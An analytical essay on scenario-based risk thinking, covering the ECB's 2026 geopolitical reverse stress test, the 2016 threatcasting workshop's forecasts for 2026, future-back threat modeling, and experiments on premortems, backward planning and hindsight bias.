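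In January 2026, a month after the ECB set its test, Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, proposed a way to handle this. Their model adds a geopolitical factor to the usual economic ones. For each scenario, it estimates how likely borrowers in each sector are to default and how much of each loan the bank would lose, then calculates the capital ratio. The ratio falls because losses reduce the bank's capital and riskier loans increase its risk-weighted assets. They call the nearest scenario that breaches the limit the "design point", a term borrowed from engineers who study how structures fail.

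They define two sets around this point. One contains breaching scenarios that resemble the design point and shows how much the details matter. The other contains every breaching scenario that is nearly as plausible, however different it looks. In the two-factor example, a tolerance of 1 in the squared distance admits (2, 1), whose squared distance is 5 against the minimum of 4, and excludes (3.33, 0), at about 11. They also require geopolitical tension to rise, which excludes the pure recession at (0, 2.5).

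The second set is more useful when opposite shocks could harm a bank. Rising interest rates might cause its borrowers to default, while falling rates might reduce the income it earns on loans. A scenario halfway between the two could leave the bank unharmed, so a search that moved in small steps from one harmful scenario would never reach the other. For this reason, Hurlin and colleagues start the search from many places. They also fix geopolitical tension at several levels and, at each level, look for the most plausible economic shock that would produce the rest of the loss.

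Both sets are still infinite, so the final step draws a large pool of candidates and cuts it to between 5 and 12 scenarios, few enough for a board to discuss. The list starts with the design point, and each addition is the candidate farthest from everything already listed. This is a good way to avoid near-duplicates, but the scenarios can differ only in the factors the model includes. For example, a model with no factor for cyberattacks will not produce a cyberattack scenario.

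The plausibility figures are less reliable than the scenarios. Hurlin and colleagues convert each distance into the probability that a random scenario would lie at least as far out. For (1.2, 1.6) this probability is 13.5%, far more than the 2.3% chance of losing 10, because it includes distant scenarios in every direction, even booms. It also rises with the number of factors in the model. Adding eight factors that don't affect the bank would raise it to 95% for the same scenario. Breuer and colleagues noticed a related problem in 2008 and set their limits by distance instead.

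A deeper difficulty is estimating the covariance matrix. Hurlin and colleagues would estimate it from history, using an index that counts newspaper articles about wars, terrorism and military tension, but they have not yet fitted the whole model to data. Grünbichler (2026), in *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price*, argues that only a market could establish what insurance against geopolitical losses should cost, and no such market exists. Without one, banks have no outside price against which to check their own judgement of what is plausible.

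The paper's formula for the ECB's target also contains an error. It lowers the capital ratio by 3% of its value instead of by 3 percentage points. The example bank's ratio would therefore fall from 15% to 14.55%, a drop of 45 basis points, which is less than a sixth of the 300 the ECB asked for.

### What the banks came up with

The ECB based the 300-basis-point target on past crises, according to its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*, published on 31 July 2026. Over the previous 15 to 20 years, when a national banking sector in the EU lost capital in a given year, the median fall was about 225 to 250 basis points. That period includes the global financial crisis and the euro area's debt crisis. The target is a little harsher, and about a fifth of the banks chose an even higher one.

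Banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that a government would support them or the economy beyond measures already approved. Excluding further government support made the loss easier to reach than it might be in reality, but the ECB did not want prudent planning to depend on a rescue.

Each bank could name up to five events and had to explain how they would cause damage, whether through financial markets, trade and the wider economy, or physical and digital attacks. Banks most often named military conflict, broken supply chains, sanctions, collapsing confidence, political instability and cyberattacks. The most common specific conflicts were an escalation of the war in Ukraine, trade disruption between China and the United States, and tensions in the Taiwan Strait. About a quarter of banks named a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the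 Strait of Hormuz.

The 110 banks described very different scenarios that led to the same loss. Some described recessions and others described stagflation, in which prices rise while the economy stalls. Interest rates rose in some scenarios and fell in others. Bad loans caused much of the loss, particularly in farming, construction, manufacturing, transport and hospitality, while in scenarios with falling rates banks lost income from lending. The ECB thought this variety showed how useful the exercise was, which seems fair, since it would have learned much less if every bank had described the same scenario.

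The severity of the shocks needed to lose 300 points varied just as widely across banks, and this is harder to interpret. A bank might need a huge shock because it is safe, or because its model responds too weakly to adverse conditions. In the two-factor example, suppose the true loss is 3x + 4y but the bank's model has halved both coefficients. The nearest scenario with a loss of 10 then appears to be four standard deviations away instead of two, and the apparent chance of such a loss drops from 2.3% to about 0.003%. The ECB recognises both explanations and regards the second as a cause for concern, but the scenario alone is not enough to tell which is right.

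Other weaknesses were more obvious. Some banks' scenarios had no clear connection to the loans that geopolitical events would threaten most. In a few cases, projected loan losses fell when they should have risen. Some banks optimistically expected to keep expanding through the crisis, which would bring in more income.

Several banks also modelled large capital losses with little strain on their cash. Supervisors measure that strain with the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's easily sold assets with the money likely to flow out in a month of stress. The median ratio fell only from 186% to 163% over the year, well above the 100% minimum. The ECB concluded that many banks' tests do not capture how losses and cash shortages feed each other. This gap is serious under the FSA's definition, by which a bank fails when others stop dealing with it, because news of a large loss could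 make them stop.

### Rescue plans that work for one bank at a time

The banks also had to say how they would respond. Where they estimated the effect, their plans would recover a material share of the lost capital. The ECB found most of the plans reasonable when it looked at each bank separately, but having so many banks with the same plan is a problem.

| Planned response | Share of banks | What could go wrong if many do it together |
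|---|---|---|
| Suspend or cut dividends | 59% | Investors turn away from bank shares in general |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% | Firms cannot borrow elsewhere, and more of them default |
| Tighten lending standards | 47% | The same credit shortage gets worse |
| Sell loan portfolios or other assets | 40% | Prices fall because most likely buyers are also selling |
| Raise new capital | 22% | Banks compete for the same nervous investors |

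Each bank had in effect assumed that the others would not react. This is the same false assumption of independence as in the waterworks example, applied to the defences against a disaster rather than its causes. Four in ten banks planned to sell assets, and if a single crisis hits them all, each sale makes the next one less effective. The ECB says that the plans could work less well but does not estimate by how much. A fair estimate would require a second round in which each bank repeats its calculation knowing the others' plans.

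No bank could have found this problem alone, because it shows up only across all 110 submissions. In 2011, the FSA suggested that supervisors might find a common event behind the failure of many firms, such as the collapse of a company that serves them all. In 2026, 44 banks listed disruption at an outside supplier among their operational risks, and 86 listed cyberattacks. If many of the 44 rely on the same supplier, its failure is a step their scenarios share, but no single bank would recognise it as shared.

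The ECB will discuss each bank's weaknesses with that bank. Serious weaknesses may affect the bank's binding capital requirement, but the test does not change the ECB's non-binding capital guidance.

### Hormuz and the news

A quarter of the banks named Hormuz, but the dates make it doubtful that they foresaw the strait's closure. Insurance Journal's *ECB Stress Test to Ask Banks Which Geopolitical Risks Would Hurt* (2025) reported the plan in July 2025, when American tariffs were already upending trade. The ECB set the terms on 12 December, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB to conduct reverse geopolitical risk stress test* (2025). *Crisis?* (Pielichata, 2026) dates the war with Iran and the closure of the strait to late February 2026, less than three months later.

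Many banks were probably still writing their submissions when the war began. *Supervisory stress testing expectations and impacts on European banks* (2026), a mid-March paper from the financial software company FIS, described the Strait of Hormuz as effectively closed, and banks had until the middle of the year to submit. Some banks may have named Hormuz before the war, but the ECB's report does not say when each bank finished, so the quarter that named it cannot be counted as a successful prediction.

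Pielichata makes nearly the opposite complaint, that some banks concentrated on tariffs and missed the crisis in the Gulf. This is partly unfair, because the ECB had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant and material to it, and explicitly not for the most likely one. A bank that lends to car exporters might lose more from tariffs than from expensive oil, so tariffs would be the right choice for it. Still, tariffs had been the big story of 2025, so these banks may also have based their scenarios on the news, in their case the previous year's.

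The share of banks that named Hormuz is not enough to show whether they were biased towards recent events. Some would name it if they were simply following the headlines, but some would also name it if they weighed the evidence properly, because a war that has begun is more likely to cause losses than one that has not. In late May the ECB itself was warning that the energy shock threatened both inflation and growth, according to DPA's *Iran war poses tough test to financial markets, ECB warns* (2026). The choices of the other three quarters are just as ambiguous, since those banks may have resisted the headlines, finished early, or had little exposure to the Gulf.

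The ECB could use the submissions it holds to examine whether banks named Hormuz because it was relevant to their business or because it was in the news. Relevance would be the more likely explanation if banks with large loans to energy-hungry industries named it much more often than the rest. If banks named it about equally often whatever their exposure, and mostly in drafts written after February, that would suggest the headlines influenced them. Even then, the ECB could test for bias by checking which scenarios banks dropped from later drafts. A bank that added Hormuz and kept its earlier scenarios learnt something from the war, but one that replaced an equally dangerous cyberattack with Hormuz may have lost a useful scenario.

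Asking banks for several scenarios would reduce the damage in either case, and the ECB recommends that they consider more than one. The selection rule proposed by Hurlin and colleagues would go further by requiring a bank that put Hormuz first to make its second scenario the plausible disaster least like Hormuz.

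## Threatcasting and its 2016 picture of 2026

The ECB let banks choose their own scenarios for reaching a fixed loss, and some may have based them on recent news. Threatcasting, a workshop method from Arizona State University and the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point, uses dice to steer people away from their first ideas. Small groups write stories about a person facing a threat ten years ahead, then work backward to what defenders could do about it. An early workshop, in August 2016, tried to picture 2026, so the target year for most of its stories has now arrived.

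### Gates and flags

*Threatcasting* (Vanatta and Johnson, 2018) divides the method into four phases. In the first, participants watch short talks by experts and list the points that seem to matter for the future. In the second, groups of three or four roll a many-sided die to pick points from the talks, which stops them from choosing only points that suit a future they already had in mind. Each group writes a story that combines its points and includes a person, a place and an event that goes badly. The group then looks at the event from the attacker's side and asks what the attacker would need.

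In the third phase, the backcast, each group places "gates" and "flags" on the timeline between the present and the story. A gate is an action defenders can take to disrupt, mitigate or recover from the threat. A flag is an event that defenders cannot control and that moves the world irreversibly towards the threat. Groups usually repeat the second and third phases three or four times.

In the fourth phase, analysts look for patterns across all the stories. After a 2017 workshop with 47 participants, four researchers studied the material separately for 30 days before comparing notes, so that no dominant personality could steer the others.

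Flags are defined more strictly than the indicators in the town's water example. A reservoir's level can fall and recover, but if a flag has to be irreversible, defenders have already lost some of their options by the time they see it.

### Baby milk and a dirty bomb

The 2016 workshop brought 25 people from the army, government, universities and business to West Point for two days. They produced fourteen futures, which Johnson published in *A Widening Attack Plain* along with the groups' worksheets. Readers can use the worksheets to follow one story through every phase.

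One of the seven expert inputs was a talk on supply chains, which warned that even a mostly secure chain usually has a weak link somewhere. For one group of four, the dice picked the flow of information through supply chains, devices that generate data and act on their own, and enemies who attack soft targets, along with four other points. The group's character was Michael Charles Hammer, a UPS warehouse manager in Brooklyn. (The name let them write "can't touch this" about the automated system he is unable to override.)

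In the story, terrorists want to bring a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material, through the port of New York. They cannot hack the port's container scanner because it has no internet connection. Instead, they wait until it breaks down and needs a spare part, then make smart homes and hospitals order huge quantities of baby milk. The automated delivery network prioritizes the milk because it spoils, which delays the spare part. The port resorts to searching a sample of containers by hand, and the bomb gets through.

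| Backcast | What the group wrote |
|---|---|
| Gates | Keep enough staff to override the system; give different kinds of goods their own delivery lanes; share information on transport capacity across the network; find other ways to scan containers |
| Flags | Homes order their own supplies; automated trucking and ordering become too intertwined to switch off; nobody can go back to manual methods |
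| Within four years | Procedures for human override; secure protocols for household devices |
| Within eight years | Separate delivery lanes; shippers hold goods back when the network is full; 3D printers make spare parts on the spot |

The group had already written how the attack worked before it began to backcast, so working backwards gave it only a list of defences. An engineer using a fault tree would also have looked for other ways to get a bomb into the city. The best gate on the list is probably the last one, a second way to scan containers, because it would help no matter what had broken the scanner. Better security for refrigerators would help only against this plot and similar ones.

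Johnson's report also contains a polished version of the group's scenario, in which the port has three scanners and two of them fail. Working forward through it reveals two problems. The terrorists hear of the breakdown late on the day before the attack, which is too late to ship a bomb from overseas, so the bomb must already be at sea or on the dock. The scenario omits this AND condition. The port also still has a working scanner, which it could reserve for containers from hostile countries. This second problem arose in the rewriting, since the group's own version had only one scanner.

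In the fourth phase, analysts grouped the story with three others about people losing control of automated systems. They advised the Army to argue for international standards on automation and human control, but left out the idea of another way to scan containers. This is understandable because the Army does not run the port, but the general advice is much harder to act on than the scanning idea it replaced.

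### Why the stories resemble each other

Johnson says that no single future is correct and that the method's power comes from combining them. But the combined futures are weaker evidence than they appear, because every group had to use one point from each of the same seven inputs. The organisers had made one of those inputs about supply chains, so supply chains appeared in story after story. Brown (2021), in *Thinking Like a Futurist*, calls this preparation "Phase Zero", which includes choosing the question, experts and participants, and considers it as important as the later phases.

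Participants drew on current news even though the exercise used dice. The milk group's worksheet cites a computer failure at Delta Air Lines from that same month. Other participants listed a hack of *Pokémon Go*, a game then only weeks old, as a flag for the coming decade.

Brown describes a clearer case from February 2020, when more than 60 people met in Arizona to imagine how weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks might combine by 2030. Reports of a new virus were spreading, and most of the 15 groups wrote their first story about a biological threat. The organisers asked for other kinds of weapon in the second round and more emphasis on cyberattacks in the third. The groups wrote 44 stories in total. Brown defends this steering as necessary because the sponsors had asked about the whole range of threats. That seems right, but it means that counting the stories can't show which threat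 is most likely, because their subjects reflect the news in the first round and the organisers' instructions in the later two.

### Comparing the report with 2025 and 2026

Johnson's report describes two main threats. The first, "War on Reality", is the use of false data to mislead people and automated systems, with AI as one of the weapons. In the second, "Efficiency is Easy to Hack", companies automate to cut costs and treat security as an afterthought, so attackers who know the companies' priorities can exploit their systems. Johnson expected attacks to spread from data to individuals' social lives, then to physical infrastructure and finally to violence, with several of these types often combined.

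| Claim in the 2016 report | How specific | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers will disrupt automated supply chains | Broad | A cyberattack on the wholesaler United Natural Foods interrupted deliveries to American grocers in June 2025; another stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for weeks that autumn |
| Attackers will use false information against chosen individuals | Broad | In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the US secretary of state and contact foreign ministers |
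| AI will find weaknesses and may act on them by itself | Fairly specific | In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out most of a spying campaign |
| Driverless trucks will be commonplace by 2025 | Specific | The company Aurora began running its first few in Texas that spring |
| A dirty bomb will explode near the Brooklyn docks in autumn 2025 | Specific | It did not |
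| Los Angeles will host the 2028 Olympics | Specific | Correct; the city won the Games in September 2017 |

The two broad claims were almost certain to come true, because both kinds of attack were already happening. Johnson illustrates the first main threat with a 2013 case in which hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of an explosion at the White House, briefly wiping $136 billion off the stock market. For supply chains, the report cites the hackers who got into the retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor. Anyone who checks the report against a year of news will find more examples of both.

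The claim about AI deserves more credit, but only partial credit, because the American defence research agency DARPA staged a contest between automated hacking systems in the same month as the workshop. The Olympics are the most precise success, since Los Angeles was still bidding for the 2024 Games at the time. But the host city has almost nothing to do with the threat in that story, which combines bombs with an attack on the internet's routers.

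A scorer also should not count everything the report left out as a miss. The report did not include the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which directly disrupted supplies, but the workshop covered only cyber threats.

It would also be unfair to mark the method down because no bomb went off in Brooklyn, since the story was a possibility and came with no probability. Flags are a better test. Johnson writes that if an expected flag fails to appear, the future it belongs to may need rethinking. Many of the 2016 flags are unsuitable for this, however:

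- Some had already happened. The first on the published list is killing by robots, and Dallas police had used a robot to kill a gunman in July 2016, although a human controlled it.
- Some were certain. One group's worksheet simply gives "November 8th, 2016", the date of the presidential election.
- Some are permanent conditions, such as "Teenagers", in a story about a boy who hacks traffic lights.
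- Some turned out to be reversible. American regulators scrapped their net neutrality rules in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a court struck them down in January 2025.

The milk group's last flag, that nobody can go back to manual methods, is much better because evidence could disprove it. In September 2025, a cyberattack on check-in software disrupted several European airports, including Heathrow and Brussels. Staff checked passengers in by hand, with long delays, so at least that industry had not passed the tipping point.

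### What a fair score would need

A fair rule has to reward a claim for being right only to the extent that it was surprising. Suppose a workshop gives a claim probability p, and a well-informed outsider at the time would have given it probability b. The workshop could then receive:

log₂(p ÷ b) points if the claim comes true, or log₂[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − b)] points if it does not

A workshop that gave a broad claim a 99% probability when outsiders gave it 95% would earn only 0.06 points if the claim came true. If it gave 50% to an event that outsiders put at 5%, it would earn 3.3 points if the event happened and lose 0.9 if it did not. Applying this rule to the 2016 stories would require inventing the probabilities.

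The scorer would also need a complete list of claims, with dates and exact wording, compiled before the outcomes were known. Otherwise the scorer could too easily remember the correct claims and forget the wrong ones. One of the fourteen stories takes place in 2050 and another at the 2028 Olympics, so those two can't be scored yet.

Warnings are also hard to score, since somebody may have prevented a threat by acting on the gates. It would help to record which gates defenders used and to score conditions that nobody was trying to prevent, such as the spread of driverless trucks. The milestones are even easier to check. Participants wanted national cyber drills and a push for encryption in household devices by about 2020, and an outsider could find out whether either happened.

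The organisers Vanatta and Johnson suggest checking their work by asking whether the nearest flag occurred on time and whether a gate had the intended effect. They also propose software that would search the internet for flags. Their paper gives no results from such a check. Brown, whose doctoral committee included Johnson, assumes that threatcasting works and supports this with examples of organisations using the reports. The technology company Cisco, for instance, had the milk story turned into a comic, which it used in planning sessions with executives from Citibank, Intel and other firms. This is decent evidence that clients find the stories useful, but not that the stories cover the right dangers, especially as vivid detail can make an event seem more likely than it is.

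### Future-back threat modeling

An organisation can test the assumptions behind a story now, without waiting ten years to score its accuracy. *Future-Back Threat Modeling* (Vu, 2026) proposes a procedure for this, which Vu first outlined in 2025 and revised in August 2026. The organisation starts from a plausible future loss and identifies what it must be assuming if it feels safe from that loss today. It rewrites each assumption as a testable claim that a particular system will stay safe enough in a particular future situation as long as the assumption holds. It then looks for evidence against each claim, for example by hiring people to attack its systems.

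In the milk story, the assumption might be that the port can screen every container for radiation even when its main scanners are down. The port could test that in an afternoon by switching the scanners off. A failed drill would justify buying portable detectors, even if the refrigerator hack in the story never happens.

Vu insists on distinguishing a test that fails from one that cannot show anything. For example, a company that sees no attackers may be safe, or it may have poor logs. Threatcasting's flags would benefit from the same distinction.

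There is little evidence for the procedure itself. Vu set up a honeypot, a decoy computer that records what attackers do to it, and made it resemble the control panel of FortiWeb, a product that protects websites. The assumption was that such a panel is sufficiently protected when exposed to the internet. In November 2025, the decoy received requests that matched a known method of attacking FortiWeb.

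Vu acknowledges that these requests may have come from automated internet-wide scans, and that a decoy with no working functions cannot show whether a real device would have been compromised. Security researchers had also reported the attack several days before the date of the requests that Vu reproduces, so nobody needed to reason back from a future loss to look for it. Vu does not claim that the demonstration validates the framework or shows that it can predict, and calls for long-term studies comparing it with existing practice.

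## Experiments on imagined failures and imagined scenarios

Vu's decoy computer could not show whether starting from a future loss reveals anything that other methods miss. Psychologists can study this more directly by giving people the same plan or event, randomly assigning them to different ways of thinking about it, and comparing the results. The results are fairly encouraging in experiments on finding causes, but discouraging in those on judging how likely an outcome is.

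### The origin of the 30% figure

Advocates of working backwards often cite *Back to the future* (1989), in which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington studied "prospective hindsight", or explaining a future event as if it had already happened. This both moves the event into the past and makes it certain. An experimenter can separate the two changes by asking an engineer why a pump might have failed last week, without saying whether it did, or why it will certainly fail next week.

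Mitchell and colleagues ran two experiments that varied whether an event was certain and whether it was set in the past. Certainty strongly affected people's explanations, but setting the event in the past did not. When people treated an event as certain, they gave longer explanations with a higher proportion of particular incidents, as opposed to general conditions. The second experiment suggested that certainty changed the kind of explanation people chose to give, not how long they spent on it.

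A backcaster therefore probably gains little from writing a pathway as a history book published in 2050. Stipulating that the outcome happens helps more. Although a pathway needs incidents, such as a fuel lorry stuck behind a flood, the preference for them can leave out standing conditions such as the lack of a second source, which was the most important weakness in the imaginary town's water supply.

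The paper is best known for a 30% figure. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the idea, wrote in 2007 that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the 30% was an increase in the number of reasons people gave when they treated the event as certain. Mitchell and colleagues never assessed the quality of those reasons. Someone who would otherwise have listed ten reasons would list about thirteen, and all three extra ones could be wrong. The Alliance for Decision Education distorts the figure further, writing that people who imagine an event has already occurred "have a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes".

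### A team explains its own failure

Klein turned prospective hindsight into the premortem, an exercise for a team about to start a project. The leader goes over the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. In some versions, the leader consults an imaginary crystal ball, which shows the failure but not the reason. Working alone, each member writes down possible reasons for the failure. The members then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all. The manager uses the list to improve the plan.

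This procedure may help people think of problems, but it also makes it easier for them to mention problems they have already noticed. McDermott (2023) describes a 2022 class in which Klein showed participants an agenda and asked for comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in it. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for military planners. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then said the program would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem, but had been reluctant to mention it.

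Only the first benefit matters to someone backcasting alone. The effects of the two benefits cannot be separated in most trials of the premortem, because people doing a premortem also use a different procedure for sharing ideas than the comparison group.

### What trials of the premortem measured

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Each student worked under one of five conditions, which included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list. After the students suggested improvements, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

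Nobody knew whether the plan would have worked, so the experiment cannot show that the less confident students were closer to the truth. If the plan was good, the premortem made their judgment worse. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) has the same problem. In that study, 53 students considered a university's plan to deal with a possible security breach by having everyone change their email passwords. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and some did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more among those who imagined failure than in either other group.

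Students in both groups started from a future outcome and explained how it came about, so the experiment compares imagining failure with imagining success, not backward with forward reasoning. Keysor and colleagues nevertheless describe imagining success as forward reasoning. In a second experiment with 43 students, they found no significant difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and those who did it in groups. This is mildly reassuring for people who backcast alone, though such a small sample could easily miss a real difference.

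Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closer to measuring whether the reasons were good. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Every team had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same project, fitting a torpedo with a fuse that detonates it near its target. A panel of senior academics scored the risks without knowing which technique had produced them, and counted a risk as good only if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

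The premortem teams found significantly more good risks and proposed better changes to the plan. The project was based on a real case in which planners had missed some serious risks, and the premortem teams were also more likely to find those. This is the best evidence that the technique helps teams find real dangers as well as list more risks. But the study covered only one project, and its 101 participants could have formed at most 25 teams of that size. Part of the advantage may come from having people write alone first. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people brainstorming in groups produced fewer unique ideas than people working individually.

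*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people made predictions about basketball or fantasy football, set health goals, or solved anagrams. Participants who imagined doing badly became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined doing well. But they also blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely to act to improve their results.

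The same could happen in organisations that backcast from their own failures. The waterworks staff might think of a storm more readily than of the generator they had neglected to refuel. An outside analyst has less reason to protect anyone's reputation, but Gandhi and colleagues studied only people explaining their own results.

Even a team that identifies its own weaknesses may not act on them. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed 68 people in ten teams on year-long video game projects. On average, each team found 17.8 reasons its project might fail and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams scaled back their games. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River nuclear site and judged the technique very favourably.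 The review had no randomly assigned comparison group, so it is better evidence that project teams like the method than that it works.

### Planning backwards towards a goal

The premortem fixes the end state but does not make people trace the steps in reverse order. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, tested that part of backcasting in four experiments. People planned a task from last step to first, from first to last, or in any order they liked, then predicted how long before the deadline they would finish.

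| Task | Participants | Time to spare: backward | Forward | No set order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get ready for a date (imaginary) | 232 students | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Write a long paper (imaginary) | 136 students | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| A real project of their own | 147 students | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| A real project of their own, with a follow-up | 187 online workers | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

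In every experiment, backward planners expected to finish later than forward planners did. Wiese and colleagues checked these predictions only in the last experiment, by asking participants two weeks later when they had actually finished. Among the 125 who had finished, forward planners took 1.93 days longer than they had predicted, and backward planners took 0.18 days longer.

The 1.75-day difference between these errors arose because backward planners predicted finishing 1.09 days later than forward planners did, and actually finished 0.66 days earlier. Wiese and colleagues reasonably attribute the improvement to the predictions, because the difference in actual finishing times was not statistically significant, but that difference still accounts for more than a third of the measured improvement. The comparison leaves out another 36 people who replied to the follow-up without having finished,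 which probably makes both groups look less optimistic than they were.

It is less clear whether backward planning works by revealing obstacles. Wiese and colleagues pool the four experiments and report that backward planners anticipated more obstacles, by an average of 0.33 standard deviations. But their listed effect sizes for the fourth experiment are almost identical to those for the first, apparently because of a copying error. The means reported for the fourth experiment imply an effect on obstacles of about 0.19, not 0.43, which would lower the average to about 0.27. In the third experiment, which also used real projects, the effect was close to zero.

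Starting from the deadline might also anchor predictions, pulling them towards the deadline whatever the planner learns along the way. Wiese and colleagues doubt that anchoring fully explains the results, since the participants had written full plans before they made their predictions. People are usually too optimistic about deadlines, so an anchor that made them more pessimistic would improve their predictions even if they had learnt nothing. But anchoring on a catastrophe would make it seem likelier whether or not people had underestimated it.

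Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017), in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*, found that backward planning made people more motivated, reduced their sense of time pressure, and raised their expectation of reaching the goal. Participants who planned backward also performed better, so some of their extra optimism may have been justified. But these experiments, like those of Wiese and colleagues, used end states that people wanted. Someone who backcasts from a war does not work harder to bring it about, so if the exercise similarly raised their expectation of war, the increase would be unjustified.

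### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

John Carroll tested this effect in *The effect of imagining an event on expectations for the event* (1978). Before the 1976 American presidential election, some people imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, students imagined either a good or a bad season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team, and those who imagined a good one were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game. Explaining why the season went that way had no further effect beyond imagining it.

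In *Explanation, imagination, and confidence in judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviewed the research on imagining and explaining and concluded that any task that makes people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. Once they adopt the hypothesis, they see the problem in its terms, read ambiguous evidence as supporting it, and look less hard for alternatives.

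In the first step of a backcast, as in a premortem, people imagine that an outcome has occurred. This makes the premortem's best-known benefit, reduced confidence in a plan, harder to interpret. Students who imagined that the flu plan had failed became less confident in it, much as people who imagined a Ford victory became less confident in Carter. The premortem may have revealed real flaws, or imagining failure may have lowered confidence as much as it would have for a perfect plan. In the experiment by Keysor and colleagues, students who imagined success did not differ significantly from those who did the unrelated task. This is evidence against a purely mechanical effect, although the students who imagined success may already have expected it.

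People who learn that an event has happened make a similar mistake. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%. Students who were told that the British had won judged that its probability had been 57% on average. Another group was falsely told that the Gurkhas had won, and their estimate for a Gurkha victory was 38%, compared with 21% among students who were not told the outcome.

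In a 2003 reprint of the paper, Fischhoff reports that the students were largely unaware of this effect. In another experiment, they tried to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but still overestimated how much they would have foreseen. Fischhoff and Beyth also found that people generally could not judge how much knowing an outcome had changed their opinions. Telling backcasters to ignore the end state when they estimate its probability is therefore unlikely to work.

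Researchers disagree about how reliable Fischhoff's result is. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists one successful replication and two failures. The successful one was a 2021 study with 890 participants. After one of the failures, in 2025, the researchers concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. A 1991 meta-analysis of 122 studies of hindsight bias found a small average effect. Hindsight bias is probably real but smaller than a jump from 34% to 57% suggests.

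Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe how the bias leads people to settle on one causal explanation of the past and neglect other reasonable ones. This may matter more to a backcaster than the inflated probability. Their suggested remedy, as the Kellogg School of Management (2012) summarises it, is to explain how outcomes that did not happen could have happened. A backcaster could do this by adding a second end state in which the disaster never comes. In the water example, that would mean explaining how the council postponed maintenance for ten years and the taps kept running. This would also help the backcaster judge how often a supposed warning sign appears in histories that end well, which an ordinary backcast leaves open.

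### Detailed stories and too many futures

Adding events to a forward scenario or a backcast can make it seem more probable, even though a combination of events cannot be more probable than any one of them. In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters at a conference to estimate probabilities. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The geometric means of their estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

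An invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone, because every future with both events is also a future with a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake of thinking otherwise the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983). The longer story is more convincing, even though it is less likely, because the invasion gives a reason for the suspension.

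A pathway to disaster occurs only if every step in it occurs. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole pathway has about an 11% chance. Adding an explanation for a weak step makes the pathway more persuasive, but it cannot make that exact sequence more probable. A forward scenario with ten such steps is equally probable and just as persuasive.

An analyst who finds each pathway too plausible can still underestimate the total danger from the whole set. Twenty independent pathways with a probability of 1% each give an 18% chance that at least one happens, which someone who dismisses them one by one may never notice. The students and mechanics who did not notice that branches had been removed from a car's fault tree also underestimated the likelihood of causes they were not shown. *Managing Overconfidence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes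 a similar experiment in which hospitality managers made the same mistake.

Asking people to think through many futures does not reliably correct this. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists considered scenarios for Canada and Japan. As they broke broad possibilities, such as Quebec's secession, into more detailed ways they could happen, each possibility seemed more likely to them, and the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one. The effect was stronger among experts who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock calls foxes, than among those who relied on one big idea, because the foxes' open-mindedness made it easier to believe too many scenarios at once.

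Suppose an expert gives a province a 50% chance of keeping its present status, a 40% chance of gaining more autonomy, a 30% chance of seceding after a referendum, and a 25% chance of seceding after an economic crisis. These add up to 145%. Dividing each by 1.45 brings the total to 100% and the combined probability of secession to 38%. But if the expert thought secession had a 20% chance before reading the scenarios, the correction has removed the inconsistency but left most of the inflation in the estimate.

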